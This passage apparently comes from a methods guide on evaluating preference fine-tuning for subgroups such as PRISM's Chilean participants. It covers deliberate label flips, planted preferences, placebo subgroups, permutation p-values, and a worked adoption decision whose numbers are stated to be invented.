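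### Flipping training labels on purpose

Deliberately flipping some training labels shows how additional errors affect a method. The flips must come before any filtering. Suppose the flip rate is already 0.2 and the labels contradict the majority model on 41% of pairs, as in SCPO's data. Flipping a random 10% of labels raises the flip rate to 0.26 and the error share among contradicting pairs from 32% to 39%. Flipping 20% raises the error share to 47%. If the new method handles errors better than ordinary fine-tuning, its lead should hold or grow.

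The developer knows which labels are flipped, so they can also check whether the method gives those pairs less weight than other contradicting pairs. Real mistakes are probably more common on close pairs, so a second set of runs should concentrate the flips on near-ties. The test labels should stay unchanged.

The developer can also plant a preference to test whether the method detects a real difference. They take a random group of participants and relabel a fifth of their pairs, in both the training and the test data, so that the shorter response always wins. If the method can't learn this preference from as many pairs as the real subgroup has, finding no gain for the real subgroup is only weak evidence that its preferences aren't distinctive.

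### Placebo subgroups

A placebo subgroup is a set of randomly chosen people whom the developer treats as a real subgroup. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used this control with 5,002 people who had rated online comments for toxicity. Their model already had a separate output for each person, and they added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. To create the placebo subgroups, they shuffled people between the groups while keeping the relative group sizes.

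The shuffled groups worked just as well. The F1 score for men was 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with the shuffled ones, and for women it was 62.3 and 62.4. No difference was statistically significant. The model had already learned from each person's own ratings, so group membership might still help predict the ratings of new people.

More recent evidence is somewhat more favourable to demographic information. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) reports that the benefits of this information become clearer when predictions are combined across people, so a placebo test should compare group averages as well as individual labels. However, one of the paper's models did about as well overall on demographic groups left out of training as on those it had seen. It may have generalized well or learned little that was specific to any group.

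To test SCPO on Chile, a developer could draw random participants from PRISM's other countries, matching the Chilean training set in numbers of people and pairs. The developer would train a placebo model on this group with the complete method, including the filter, and score it on the Chilean test participants. Repeating this with new random groups shows how well the method serves Chileans when it trains on people from other countries.

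If *r* of *N* placebo models score at least as high as the model trained on Chileans, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{N+1}.$$

*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) uses this formula with placebo words. The smallest possible *p* is 0.05 with 19 placebos and 0.01 with 99. Running 99 is feasible for a reward model as small as OpenAssistant's.

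Training could have worked even if the *p*-value is high, because all the models might have improved by correcting mistakes that the majority model makes about everyone. In that case, the developer should train on the much larger pooled dataset.

### A worked decision with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 40 test participants from a subgroup, with 30 pairs each, and is deciding whether to replace ordinary fine-tuning with a new filtering method. Before looking at the test data, the developer decides to adopt the method only if the 95% interval for its gain on the full test is above zero, the method beats all 19 placebo models, and the gain persists when 10% of the training labels are flipped.

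| Pairs answered correctly | Ordinary fine-tuning | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing (of 720) | 626 (86.9%) | 605 (84.0%) |
| Contradicting (of 480) | 130 (27.1%) | 180 (37.5%) |
| All (of 1,200) | 756 (63.0%) | 785 (65.4%) |

The new method gains 10 points on the contradicting test and 2.4 on the full test. On the full test, it gets 110 pairs right that ordinary fine-tuning gets wrong, and misses 81 that ordinary fine-tuning gets right. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the full-test gain would be 1.15 points and its interval would run from 0.2 to 4.7. The method would then pass, because the interval excludes zero.

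The gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so the standard error of the average gain is 8.5/√40, or 1.34, and the confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 5.1. Three of the 19 placebo models also score at least 65.4% on the same test participants, which gives a *p*-value of 4/20, or 0.2. With 10% of the training labels flipped, the average gain falls to 0.4 points.

The developer rejects the method. Testing it on 160 people might narrow the interval enough to exclude zero, but it would not explain why models trained on random people sometimes do just as well. The next step is to train on everyone's pairs and see whether adding the subgroup's data improves the results.
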